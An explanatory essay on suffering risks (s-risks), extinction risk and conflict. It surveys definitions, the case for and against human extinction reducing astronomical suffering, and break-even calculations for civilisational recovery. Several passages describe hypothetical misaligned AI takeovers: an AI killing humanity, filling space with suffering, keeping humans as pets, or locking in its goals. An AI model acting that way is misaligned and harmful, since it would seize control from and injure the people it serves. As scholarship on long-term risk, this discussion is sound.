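# How Extinction Risk, AI Risk and Conflict Can Raise or Lower the Risk of Astronomical Suffering

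## What do extinction risk, s-risk, AI risk and conflict mean?

Researchers who study humanity's long-term future try to prevent both human extinction and suffering on an astronomical scale. Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, whether or not anything intelligent succeeds it. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. People have worried about humanity causing its own extinction since the first atomic bomb. Researchers began studying s-risks only in the 2010s, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, has guessed that fewer than fifty people in the world work explicitly on reducing them.

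"AI risk" and "conflict" refer to causes, whereas extinction risk and s-risk refer to outcomes. A cause such as AI, war or a pandemic can lead to extinction, astronomical suffering, both or neither. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, describes four scenarios that begin with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the first, the AI wipes out humanity and nothing worse follows. In the second, it wipes out humanity and then simulates many alien civilisations full of suffering. In the third, humans survive but the AI fills the universe with severe suffering. In the fourth, it keeps humans as something like pets, stunted but in no great pain. All four are AI takeovers, outcomes in which misaligned AI gains lasting control over the future. Claiming to have lowered "AI risk" is therefore not very informative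 without saying which of the four became less likely.

Causes also differ in how much suffering they could produce. An asteroid could kill everyone, but it could not create trillions of new sufferers. Max Daniel made this distinction in a conference talk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks* (2017). He judged superintelligent AI and artificial sentience far more relevant to s-risks than asteroids or biosecurity.

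Conflict can lead to extinction if weapons kill everyone, but Daniel described a different mechanism by which it could lead to s-risks. Agents who compete for the same resources may turn to tactics that leave them all worse off and cause great suffering, even if every one of them dislikes suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. A risk factor, such as smoking for lung cancer, is a condition that makes a bad outcome more likely or more severe but is not itself that outcome.

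### Bostrom's definition and the objection to it

The wider term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used "existential" only for dangers that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

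The second half of that definition includes disasters that people survive. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into the more advanced form he calls posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity is reached but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value. His candidates for a bang include nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example of such a superintelligence, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

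Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is broader than humanity. If an AI killed every human and went on to build a rich civilisation, humans would be extinct, but it would be debatable whether intelligent life had lost its potential. The definition also rests on a value judgement. Bostrom acknowledges that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing, so if Schopenhauer had been right that non-existence is better, humanity's end would not be an existential disaster.

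In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor called it unfortunate that the single term "existential risk" covers both events that lead to vast suffering and events that merely end humanity or stunt it. They pointed out that many value systems agree that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. They also complained that people had come to use "existential risk" as a synonym for "extinction risk", which ignores the quality of the future. They proposed a separate category of suffering risks, a term they credit in essence to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik.

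The complaint is fair. Bostrom's four groups separate extinction from bad survival, but each measures a future by the good it lacks. An empty universe and a universe full of torture both score close to zero on that measure, though most people would not consider them equally bad.

Other critics have found the definition too narrow for nearly the opposite reason. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it sets a needlessly high threshold and excludes mass suffering that humanity survives. Bostrom did classify a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as "endurable", because he thought humanity could eventually recover. This criticism concerns atrocities on a scale that has already occurred, whereas Althaus and Gloor were worried about suffering many orders of magnitude larger.

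### Two yardsticks for astronomical suffering

How much larger? Two answers are in circulation, and they can disagree.

Daniel's talk gave an absolute definition of s-risks. He extended Bostrom's two dimensions, scope and severity. Scope goes beyond all future human generations to include all sentient life in the universe, and severity goes beyond the loss of everything valuable to include the presence of things worth avoiding at any time. He defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. He compared the severity to that of factory farming, but factory farming itself does not qualify because, as *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) explains, the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

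Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in 2019, instead defines suffering risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average amount of suffering across possible futures, weighted by probability. Althaus and Gloor count only suffering that present action could influence.

An example from the same essay shows how an event can pass the absolute test but barely register on the relative one. Suppose an event would create 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Those 10^25 beings are around a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived, so the event easily passes the absolute test if we count human lives. (Counting insects too would require a bigger number, but the logic is the same.) Now add an invented forecast in which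 there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that 1% of a population of 10^35 ends up equally miserable. One per cent of 10^35 is 10^33, and a thousandth of that is 10^30, so we should expect at least 10^30 miserable beings. The event's 10^25 is only one part in a hundred thousand of that. Althaus and Gloor present the case as an s-risk, but whether it is one by their own later wording depends on a forecast that they do not give.

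The opposite disagreement is also possible. If humanity were certain never to leave Earth, a few centuries of global tyranny might cause a large share of all future suffering without vastly exceeding the suffering that has already occurred on Earth.

The absolute definition sets a fixed threshold, which an event in a large enough civilisation can pass while making almost no difference to how good or bad the future is. The relative definition tracks what matters for a decision, but its threshold changes whenever someone revises a forecast, so people with different expectations will disagree about what counts as an s-risk. Most writers use the absolute wording. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives both, and Knutsson, eight years later, quotes an absolute one.

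### Where s-risks and existential risks overlap

Daniel's title calls s-risks the worst existential risks, and ignoranceprior and colleagues also class them as existential risks, since a universe of suffering would surely curtail the potential of intelligent life. This classification is plainly right for a universe that contains little besides suffering, but it is harder to apply to futures that contain both vast suffering and much else.

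A civilisation spread over many galaxies might have 10^35 people, of whom 99% flourish and 1% suffer greatly. That 1% is 10^33 beings, and their suffering would far exceed the absolute threshold for an s-risk. Knutsson says that writers generally count mixed outcomes as s-risks if they contain vast amounts of severe suffering. Someone who thinks that great happiness can outweigh great suffering may well say that this civilisation has roughly fulfilled its potential, despite a terrible flaw that people ought to fix. On that view, the future is an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe. Daniel conceded this point in a caveat to his own talk, using the harsher example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness.

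Baumann notes that someone might instead hold that a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering. If "potential" means the potential for such a future, every s-risk threatens it and is therefore an existential risk by definition. The dispute is about what "potential" means, so no fact about the future could settle it. On either reading, some existential risks are not s-risks, because an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe with nobody in it to suffer.

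The examples below draw on Baumann and on ignoranceprior and colleagues. "Suffering subroutines" are parts of a larger computation that can themselves suffer.

| Outcome | Example | Existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction alone | A pandemic kills everyone and leaves an empty universe | Yes |
| S-risk alone | Humanity thrives in space while its computers run vast numbers of suffering subroutines | Depends on what "potential" means |
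| Both | Misaligned AI kills everyone, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Yes |
| Neither | A utopian future | No |

The last row also includes bad futures. A future in which an AI keeps humans as pets involves neither extinction nor astronomical suffering, but it is still an existential catastrophe because humanity never recovers its freedom to grow.

### How suffering on that scale could come about

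Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by mechanism. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing a goal. The most efficient method causes a great deal of suffering, and whoever is in charge either does not care or will not accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is an example on a smaller scale, since farmers do not cage hens in order to make them suffer. A larger version might come from an advanced AI that runs huge numbers of detailed simulations of people to predict their behavior. If the simulated people can feel, the simulations could make them suffer. Baumann also mentions learning systems trained with something like pain, and entertainment that uses sentient characters.

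Agential s-risks involve an agent who intends the harm. Sadism is the obvious motive, though Baumann gives equal space to hatred between groups and the urge to punish. He also places conflict here, partly because war feeds all of these motives and partly because a side in an escalating war might try to make its enemy yield by threatening the worst outcome it can bring about. Daniel instead listed conflict as a separate route, alongside accident and evil intent. This separation has some merit, because someone who makes a threat plans the harm deliberately but may sincerely hope never to carry it out. That is very different from sadism and would need different safeguards. Daniel also thought that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about, though he had no data to support this judgement.

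Natural s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals starve, get sick and eat one another, and if similar life were common on other planets, or spread through the cosmos by itself, the total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann finds this type the least worrying because nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering that large. If humans brought wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, he would class the result as an incidental s-risk, since people would have caused it.

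According to its abstract, the 2018 version of the typology also separated s-risks by action from s-risks by omission. In an s-risk by action, a civilisation or its machines cause the suffering, as in all the simulation cases. In an s-risk by omission, the suffering arises without them and they fail to stop it when they could. Baumann dropped the distinction from the 2022 text but kept the idea in a footnote. If wild animals on other planets are already suffering, he writes, "risk" is an odd word for something that is happening now, and the remaining risk is that nobody will do what could be done about it. The distinction matters to the value of survival because only a civilisation that still exists can fail to stop such suffering or correct that failure.

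He presents all these scenarios as informed guesses meant to illustrate s-risks. He allows that together they may make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from sources nobody has yet imagined, much as a medieval scholar listing future dangers would have left out the atomic bomb.

### Why space settlement and digital minds set the scale

Nothing that happens to eight billion people on one planet is astronomical in the required sense. If 1% of them lead wretched lives, that is eighty million people. This is a moral emergency, but the number is small compared with 10^33, which is the same share of a far larger population. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly says that in a large enough population, a disaster that affects a tiny fraction of people could still amount to astronomical suffering. Knutsson accordingly treats the ability to create great numbers of new beings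 as a basic risk factor. With a fixed population, lives could be horrible and very long, but the total suffering would stay limited.

Two developments could remove that limit. One is space settlement, the spread of a civilisation or its machines beyond Earth. Althaus and Gloor argue that almost any powerful agent would want to settle space, whatever its goals, because doing so brings control over the most resources. A misaligned AI would have the same reason to expand as a human empire.

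The other is the digital mind, which runs on computer hardware, though whether such minds could suffer is disputed. A digital mind might need far less room and material than a body, and a computer can copy it like any other program. It might also run fast. Daniel illustrated this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants an uploaded human mind to work as a household servant. She refuses, so he speeds up her time, and while he waits a few seconds she endures months of solitary confinement. One victim does not make this an s-risk, as Daniel says, but many copies on hardware spread across star systems would.

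Both developments can multiply happiness as readily as misery, but s-risk researchers are worried by the precedent of the Industrial Revolution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that it sped up economic growth enormously and also led to factory farming, with the number of land animals killed for meat rising from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. These figures are estimates of what has already happened, and extending the pattern to space colonization is an analogy.

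AI matters to both multipliers because it could make settlement and computing on that scale feasible. It could also cause lock-in, in which values, institutions or goals stay fixed for a very long time, because an AI with a settled goal has reason to ensure that its successors share it. But s-risks do not strictly require AI. Baumann gives the example of spreading wildlife to other planets, which requires no thinking machines or digital minds.

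### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

A future with vast numbers of beings could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and people differ over which possibility should guide their choices. A downside-focused view is a moral view that in practice gives priority to making bad outcomes less likely, while an upside-focused view in practice gives priority to securing very good futures. Someone with a downside-focused view may still welcome the prospect of a flourishing galaxy but spend their effort on preventing one full of suffering.

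The guide describes several views that lead to a downside focus. Some people think an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Others, including negative utilitarians, give absolute priority to preventing the worst suffering, so no amount of happiness could justify more of it. A milder view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. The main example of an upside-focused view is classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering on the same scale, so a very large good can justify a small risk of great suffering.

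The words "in practice" matter because the two labels describe a person's values and forecasts taken together. A classical utilitarian who came to believe that the future would probably be dreadful, or that disasters are much easier to prevent than utopias are to build, would start giving priority to bad outcomes without changing any moral principles.

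## Would human extinction prevent astronomical suffering?

If a human civilisation might one day fill space with suffering, a virus that killed every human on Earth would prevent that future, which is an uncomfortable implication for downside-focused views. Lukas Gloor examines this reasoning in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), and Brian Tomasik discusses some of the same reasoning in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). Both analyse the consequences, but Gloor writes that altruists with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk, and Tomasik writes that people should never support catastrophes, even in the unlikely event that these turned out to be good for the far future.

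The argument covers extinction from causes other than AI, since an AI that killed everyone might settle space itself. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. If humans die out, they will never settle space.
2. Without space settlement, humans cannot cause suffering on an astronomical scale.
3. Nobody else is likely to cause that much suffering in their place, and there is little suffering elsewhere that surviving humans would have stopped.
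4. So extinction lowers the expected amount of astronomical suffering.

Extinct humans cannot settle space, but their extinction would prevent space colonization only if nothing they had built carried on without them. If a virus killed everyone after self-repairing machines had started mining the asteroids, the expansion might continue. Gloor cautiously writes that extinction would "greatly reduce" the probability of space colonization.

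Gloor notes an exception to the link between space settlement and s-risks in a footnote. A civilisation that never left Earth could in theory use all the energy it could get to run suffering digital minds, though he adds that there would be far more suffering if the same thing happened around every reachable star. This exception matters if humanity survives and stays on Earth, but it doesn't weaken the argument about extinction, because an extinct civilisation can't run digital minds.

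Most of the dispute is about the third step. It could fail because another species on Earth develops technology, because wild animals go on suffering, because aliens fill the space humans left empty, or because nobody remains to help victims elsewhere.

### A second technological species on Earth

If humans went extinct, evolution would have plenty of time to produce another intelligent species. Humans evolved within about 400 million years of the first bony fish and insects. Tomasik estimates that life on Earth has about a billion years left, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a figure of perhaps 500 million in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

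How much evolution it would take to produce another intelligent species depends on what killed the humans. If a nuclear winter left nothing more complex than cockroaches, most of the evolution that led to human intelligence would have to happen again. An engineered virus might kill only people and leave other large-brained animals alive. Tomasik gives the example of whales and dolphins, whose brains grew sharply relative to their bodies about 35 million years ago. Their encephalization quotient, the usual measure of relative brain size, rose from 0.5 to 2.1, and some later reached 4 or 5, compared with about 7 for humans. One theory is that human brains grew through social competition, and other social mammals compete too.

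There are reasons to doubt that another species would colonise space if humans went extinct. Dinosaurs lasted at least 135 million years without building a civilisation, and Tomasik finds it hard to imagine how a species could develop written records underwater. He also appeals to the "Great Filter", a name for whatever makes spacefaring civilisations so rare. He suspects that most of the improbable steps towards such a civilisation lie in humanity's past, in which case a successor would have to get through some of them again. His "naive guess" is that another species would have about a 10% chance of colonising space.

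Tomasik thinks such a species could be kinder than humans if it resembled bonobos and much less kind if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. He leans towards thinking it would be less compassionate, because humans value compassion a lot and a random other species would probably value something else more. Simon Knutsson objected that a species has to cooperate rather than fight endlessly to settle space, so any that managed it might be more peaceful than humans are now. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule could also keep the peace, and so could strong loyalty within a group that cares nothing for outsiders. The reply is persuasive, because the powerful can cooperate with each other and still treat the powerless badly, as humans do in factory farms.

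Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. What people would value after careful reflection probably depends in part on human culture and brain structure, so a human civilisation is more likely to share those values than a non-human one. In their example, Ana expects human space settlement to be bad, so she should expect settlement by another species to be even worse, which gives her a reason to want humans to survive. Chris expects human settlement to be good, so he should favour human survival more strongly if settlement by another species would be bad than if it would only be less good.

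Ana has a real reason, but how much it matters depends on how likely the replacement is. Suppose surviving humans would certainly settle space, and she expects this to cause 100 units of suffering. With Tomasik's 10% chance of replacement, a successor twice as bad as humans would add 20 units in expectation, so extinction would still reduce expected suffering by 80 units. The successor would have to be ten times as bad as humans to cancel the reduction, or five times as bad if surviving humans had only an even chance of settling space. The 10% is a guess, and the other numbers are only illustrations. Tomasik likewise concludes that the scenario is unlikely to dominate as long as the new civilisation is not more than several times worse.

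### Wild animals after humans

Human extinction would end factory farming but not animal suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give figures of about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per human. Most small species produce huge numbers of young that die soon afterwards, often painfully. It is very unclear whether the average wild animal's life is bad overall, and the answer depends heavily on how much weight insects get. Humans have been causing wild populations to shrink, so those populations would probably grow again once people were gone.

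For anyone who thinks these lives are mostly bad, that is a serious drawback, but it still falls short of the absolute threshold for an s-risk. Animals have been suffering for roughly 400 million years, counting from Tomasik's date for the first insects and bony fish. Another billion years at the same rate would add two and a half times the past total, whereas a civilisation spread over many galaxies could increase that total by many orders of magnitude.

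The cause of extinction also matters. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They warned that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If mirror bacteria caused human extinction, they might also kill much of the world's wildlife.

Human survival would not necessarily reduce wild animal suffering either. Future people might use biotechnology to improve the animals' lives, or they might take wild animals to other planets.

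### Aliens, and suffering that nobody stops

If humans leave their part of the universe empty, another civilisation may eventually settle it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a series of posts, assumes that, without further information, we should expect a civilisation descended from humans to do about as much good or harm as any other. On that assumption, preventing "pure" extinction from nuclear war or disease is much less valuable than it seems.

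The same reasoning weakens the case that extinction prevents suffering. If aliens would settle the same space and treat the beings in it about as well as humans would, human extinction would prevent only the suffering that would otherwise occur before the aliens arrive or in places they never reach.

Aliens might also suffer, and human extinction would leave no humans to help them. If humans could have helped, that suffering would be an s-risk by omission. Gloor thinks such risks matter less than s-risks by action, for two reasons. The observable universe appears to be empty, so there may be no aliens to help. Even if there were, humanity could help them only if it first put compassionate values firmly in control of the future, which he considers arguably unlikely. He allows one possible exception, in which a superintelligent AI with good values bargains with AIs elsewhere in the universe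 to reduce suffering there.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less willing to disregard omission. They suggest that with more moral or empirical insight, people might discover that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter. If many of these are in a bad state and future agents could help them, that would be another reason to keep humanity alive, including for people who care mainly about suffering.

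Gloor's observation that the universe appears empty is much stronger evidence against nearby alien empires than against the kind of discovery that Brauner and Grosse-Holz have in mind. A civilisation that was rebuilding whole galaxies might be visible from Earth, but animals starving on a distant planet would not be, and neither would a form of suffering that nobody yet recognises.

His point about compassionate control is harder to answer. For the prospect of rescue to outweigh the case for extinction, there would have to be a great deal of suffering within reach, and humanity's descendants would have to be able and willing to relieve it without causing more than they prevented. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept a similar limit on the hope that future people might decide against settling space. Only fairly well-meaning agents would make that choice for moral reasons, and the worst futures probably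 have indifferent or malicious agents in charge. The possibility of rescue therefore makes the argument for extinction less secure, but nobody has the evidence about suffering elsewhere that would be needed to overturn it.

### How likely is extinction without AI?

The older estimates come from the Global Catastrophic Risks Survey of 2008, in which experts estimated risks up to 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%, with AI and nanotechnology weapons at 5% each. These were personal judgements, and the survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its breakdown by number of deaths, which Tomasik reproduces, is still useful because it separates the risk of a billion deaths from the risk of extinction.

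| Catastrophe before 2100 | Extinction | More than 1 billion dead | More than 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 5% | 60% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Wars of every kind | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | 10% | 25% |

Respondents gave nuclear war and an engineered pandemic the same median chance of killing a billion people, but thought the pandemic twice as likely to cause human extinction. That difference is relevant to why Tomasik changed his mind about preventing catastrophes. In 2013 he thought even people concerned only with suffering might have reason to prevent them, because survivors could end up in a more hostile world. In a note added in 2015 he was less hopeful about this, mainly because malicious biotechnology seemed to carry a real chance of complete extinction, not just mayhem.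 He stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from advanced AI, though this was not an endorsement of the disasters.

A larger exercise in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so the extinction figures include scenarios in which some people survive.

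Those forecasts include AI, so the chance of extinction from everything else should be lower. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that months of debate produced very little agreement, and that the largest disagreement was about AI. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biological risks were less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear war. But the organisers feared spreading dangerous information, so they asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main tournament, and only seven biorisk experts completed its final round. The evidence is therefore especially thin for extinction from engineered pathogens, which is the argument's most common example.

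*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reviews more recent work. Researchers have used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. No comparable survival record exists for human-made threats. One analysis of engineered pathogens describes the chance of full extinction as "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Critics have called his pandemic and climate figures too high, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such numbers involve some guesswork.

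### Why most catastrophes would leave survivors

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. People live in almost every environment on Earth, so a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction, since it would need to spread almost everywhere and be extraordinarily lethal or cause infertility on a similar scale. Even the European diseases that killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas left survivors.

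Nuclear war probably would not cause extinction either. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked sunlight. Nearly three billion would survive, and another team expects less smoke and milder effects. Extinction is more likely if disasters coincide, because a society recovering from nuclear war would struggle to stop an engineered virus. But ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several of these threats combined.

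Deliberate attempts to kill everyone are the hardest to judge, because the attacker could adapt to whatever defences people put up. Few groups have wanted to kill anything close to everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and hoped to wipe out humanity, but it planned to spare its several thousand members.

The argument changes if a catastrophe leaves survivors, because their descendants might still rebuild and settle space. Gloor guesses that about 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay settlement.

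## Could surviving a catastrophe leave a worse future?

A nuclear war that killed five billion people would still leave about three billion, whose descendants might one day settle space. Anyone trying to prevent astronomical suffering would then care what sort of civilisation those descendants built. Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk is mostly about how a disaster short of extinction would change the survivors' politics. He found it plausible that the far future would contain more suffering as a result.

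### How a disaster could lead to an AI race

Tomasik argues that a catastrophe causes dislocation, which makes war more likely. In his view, war speeds up a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and the race leaves less room for compromise about what the AGI will be for.

Tomasik's evidence that war causes races is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first bomb during the Second World War, in a project that employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, and Pakistan's out of the harsh terms it had to accept after its 1971 war with India. Tomasik infers that war makes governments spend heavily on technology, take risks to get it first and distrust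 the rivals they would need to cooperate with. He expects AGI to tempt governments in the same way, because whoever builds it first could take over the world.

Compromise matters because people whose main concern is suffering are too few to decide alone what an AGI should do. They could bargain for safeguards, such as limits on suffering subroutines, in a slow, cooperative project, but in a race each side would use whatever crude system worked first. Tomasik guessed that the future after a race might be worse than the future after a cautious project by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%".

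The nuclear precedent supports only part of this chain. The United States could build the bomb because the war had left its factories standing. A country that had lost its power grid and most of its engineers could not compete to build AGI, however hostile it had become. The argument best fits a disaster that makes governments fearful and bitter without destroying their industry, such as a severe pandemic that each side blames on the other. After a deeper collapse, the race would begin generations later, among people whose hostilities had other causes.

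Tomasik also argues that a deeper collapse, one that threw humanity back to a much earlier stage, could easily lead to a worse society than today's. He considers contemporary society remarkably humane by historical standards, citing Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* on the long decline of violence and slavery, and society might not turn out as well a second time. One possibility is a technologically advanced dictatorship, since military conflict would probably push survivors to improve their technology but nothing comparable would push them towards democracy.

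This assumes that history could have gone differently. Perhaps only fairly open and peaceful societies can become technologically advanced, in which case the survivors' descendants would end up with a society similar to today's. Tomasik takes that possibility seriously, but he thinks the chance that present actions can affect whether compromise prevents an AGI race is "definitely above 33%".

### Why the survivors might do better

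A shared danger can bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of campers made peace when they faced a problem they could only solve together. Tomasik suggests that cooperation on climate change could prepare governments for the harder task of cooperating on AGI. He also considers whether a catastrophe might slow technology down, giving people more time to think about its dangers, and whether hardship might make people take suffering more seriously. Many of the people he knew who cared most about suffering had been through severe trauma or depression.

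Tomasik is unsure about all of this, and with good reason. Slower technology can also mean slower growth in wisdom and prosperity. People who are poor and frightened usually pay less attention to the welfare of strangers, let alone that of computer programs that might be sentient. The campers made peace to solve a problem, not in response to a disaster that had already happened, so the study is better evidence for working together against catastrophes than for any benefit of suffering one. The Second World War did lead to the United Nations, but that war would not have happened without the First, and he thinks wars usually cause more wars.

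Survivors of a catastrophe might build a more democratic world because less oil and metal would be easy to extract. Some political scientists believe that natural resources help authoritarian governments stay in power. Other researchers think authoritarian governments simply extract resources faster, and some find that resources help democracy, so this argument deserves little weight.

### How much worse would the rebuilt civilisation have to be?

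Tomasik's 2013 argument applied only if humanity survived. In 2015 he withdrew his support for reducing non-AI existential risks, mainly because some of them might kill everyone, but he did not retract the claim that survivors might be more hostile. The same disaster could leave hostile survivors or none. Someone concerned only with suffering would count the first possibility as a reason to prevent the disaster and the second as a reason against preventing it.

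In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor reduces the problem to how likely a catastrophe is to delay space settlement rather than prevent it, and how much better or worse the second civilisation would be than the first. He guesses that large biological and nuclear catastrophes would have an 80–93% chance of delaying settlement rather than preventing it. He doesn't estimate the difference between the two civilisations, but simple algebra shows how large it would need to be.

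Let r be the chance that humanity recovers after the catastrophe and goes on to settle space. Let s₁ be the expected astronomical suffering on the present path, and s₂ the expected amount if humanity recovers.

- If someone prevents the catastrophe, expected suffering is s₁.
- If the catastrophe happens, expected suffering is r × s₂, because without recovery there is no suffering on this scale.

Preventing the catastrophe lowers expected suffering only if r × s₂ is greater than s₁. Dividing both sides by r × s₁ gives the break-even condition:

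s₂/s₁ > 1/r

For prevention to reduce suffering, the rebuilt civilisation must be more than 25% worse than the present one at r = 0.80, or more than about 7.5% worse at r = 0.93. Gloor thought, without much confidence, that things would more likely than not be worse after recovery, but he tentatively judged that they would not be worse by enough for prevention to reduce suffering. If he is right, and the work has no other relevant effects, preventing these catastrophes slightly raises expected astronomical suffering.

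The size of this increase depends on how likely the catastrophe was. Gloor writes that preventing all biological and nuclear risk would make space settlement 10–20% more likely, but this holds only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Suppose its chance is 10%, r is 0.80, and the rebuilt civilisation would be no worse than the present one. Expected suffering without prevention is then 0.98 × s₁, so prevention raises it by only about 2%. If the same work also made the world stable enough to reduce s₁ by 2%, that would cancel this increase. Gloor expects some efforts against non-AI risks to make the world more stable, and this side benefit could easily determine whether prevention raises or lowers expected suffering overall.

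The threshold also varies widely between catastrophes. In the 2008 expert survey, the median estimate was a 10% chance of a nuclear war killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of one causing extinction. If these medians are taken at face value, about a tenth of the nuclear wars that kill more than a billion people would kill everyone. The table repeats this division for other threats and assumes that any survivors would eventually settle space. The results are only illustrative because dividing one median by another is crude.

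| Catastrophe that kills over a billion people | Share that kill everyone | r | How much worse the rebuilt civilisation must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 0.99 | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |

Someone who expected the rebuilt civilisation to be 15% worse would conclude that preventing nuclear war reduces expected suffering but preventing an engineered pandemic increases it. This example illustrates Tomasik's change of mind with numbers. His original argument is strongest for disasters that almost certainly leave survivors, because prevention then reduces expected suffering even if the rebuilt civilisation would be only slightly worse.

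### What the break-even condition assumes

Recovery in this calculation has to mean reaching space settlement. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats the route as a series of stages, from a struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial society to interstellar settlement, and allows civilisation to collapse more than once along the way. If survivors had to pass three such stages, each with a 95% chance of success, r would be only 0.86. Gloor thinks only an unlikely combination of causes could trap humanity in a cycle of repeated collapses.

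The condition also assumes that nobody else causes astronomical suffering if humanity fails to recover. If another species evolved and caused a tenth as much suffering as humanity would on its present path, the requirement at r = 0.80 would fall from 25% to 22.5%.

Delay counts for nothing in this calculation, even if it lasts thousands of years, because galaxies last for billions. A civilisation that settled space 20,000 years late would have almost as much room for happiness or misery as one that settled it on time. Gloor cites Bostrom's estimate that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

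Finally, the break-even condition considers only astronomical suffering, so it leaves out the catastrophe's own victims. Most moral views would treat billions of deaths as a decisive reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though that number is tiny beside astronomical suffering. Gloor says that most plausible views strongly favour the present path over starting again.

### How likely is recovery?

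Luisa Rodriguez wrote a draft on this question in 2019 and 2020, and later posted it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She imagined that the survivors' descendants had returned to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several places after the last ice age, so she expected it to arise again wherever the climate allowed. It is harder to predict whether industry would return, because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

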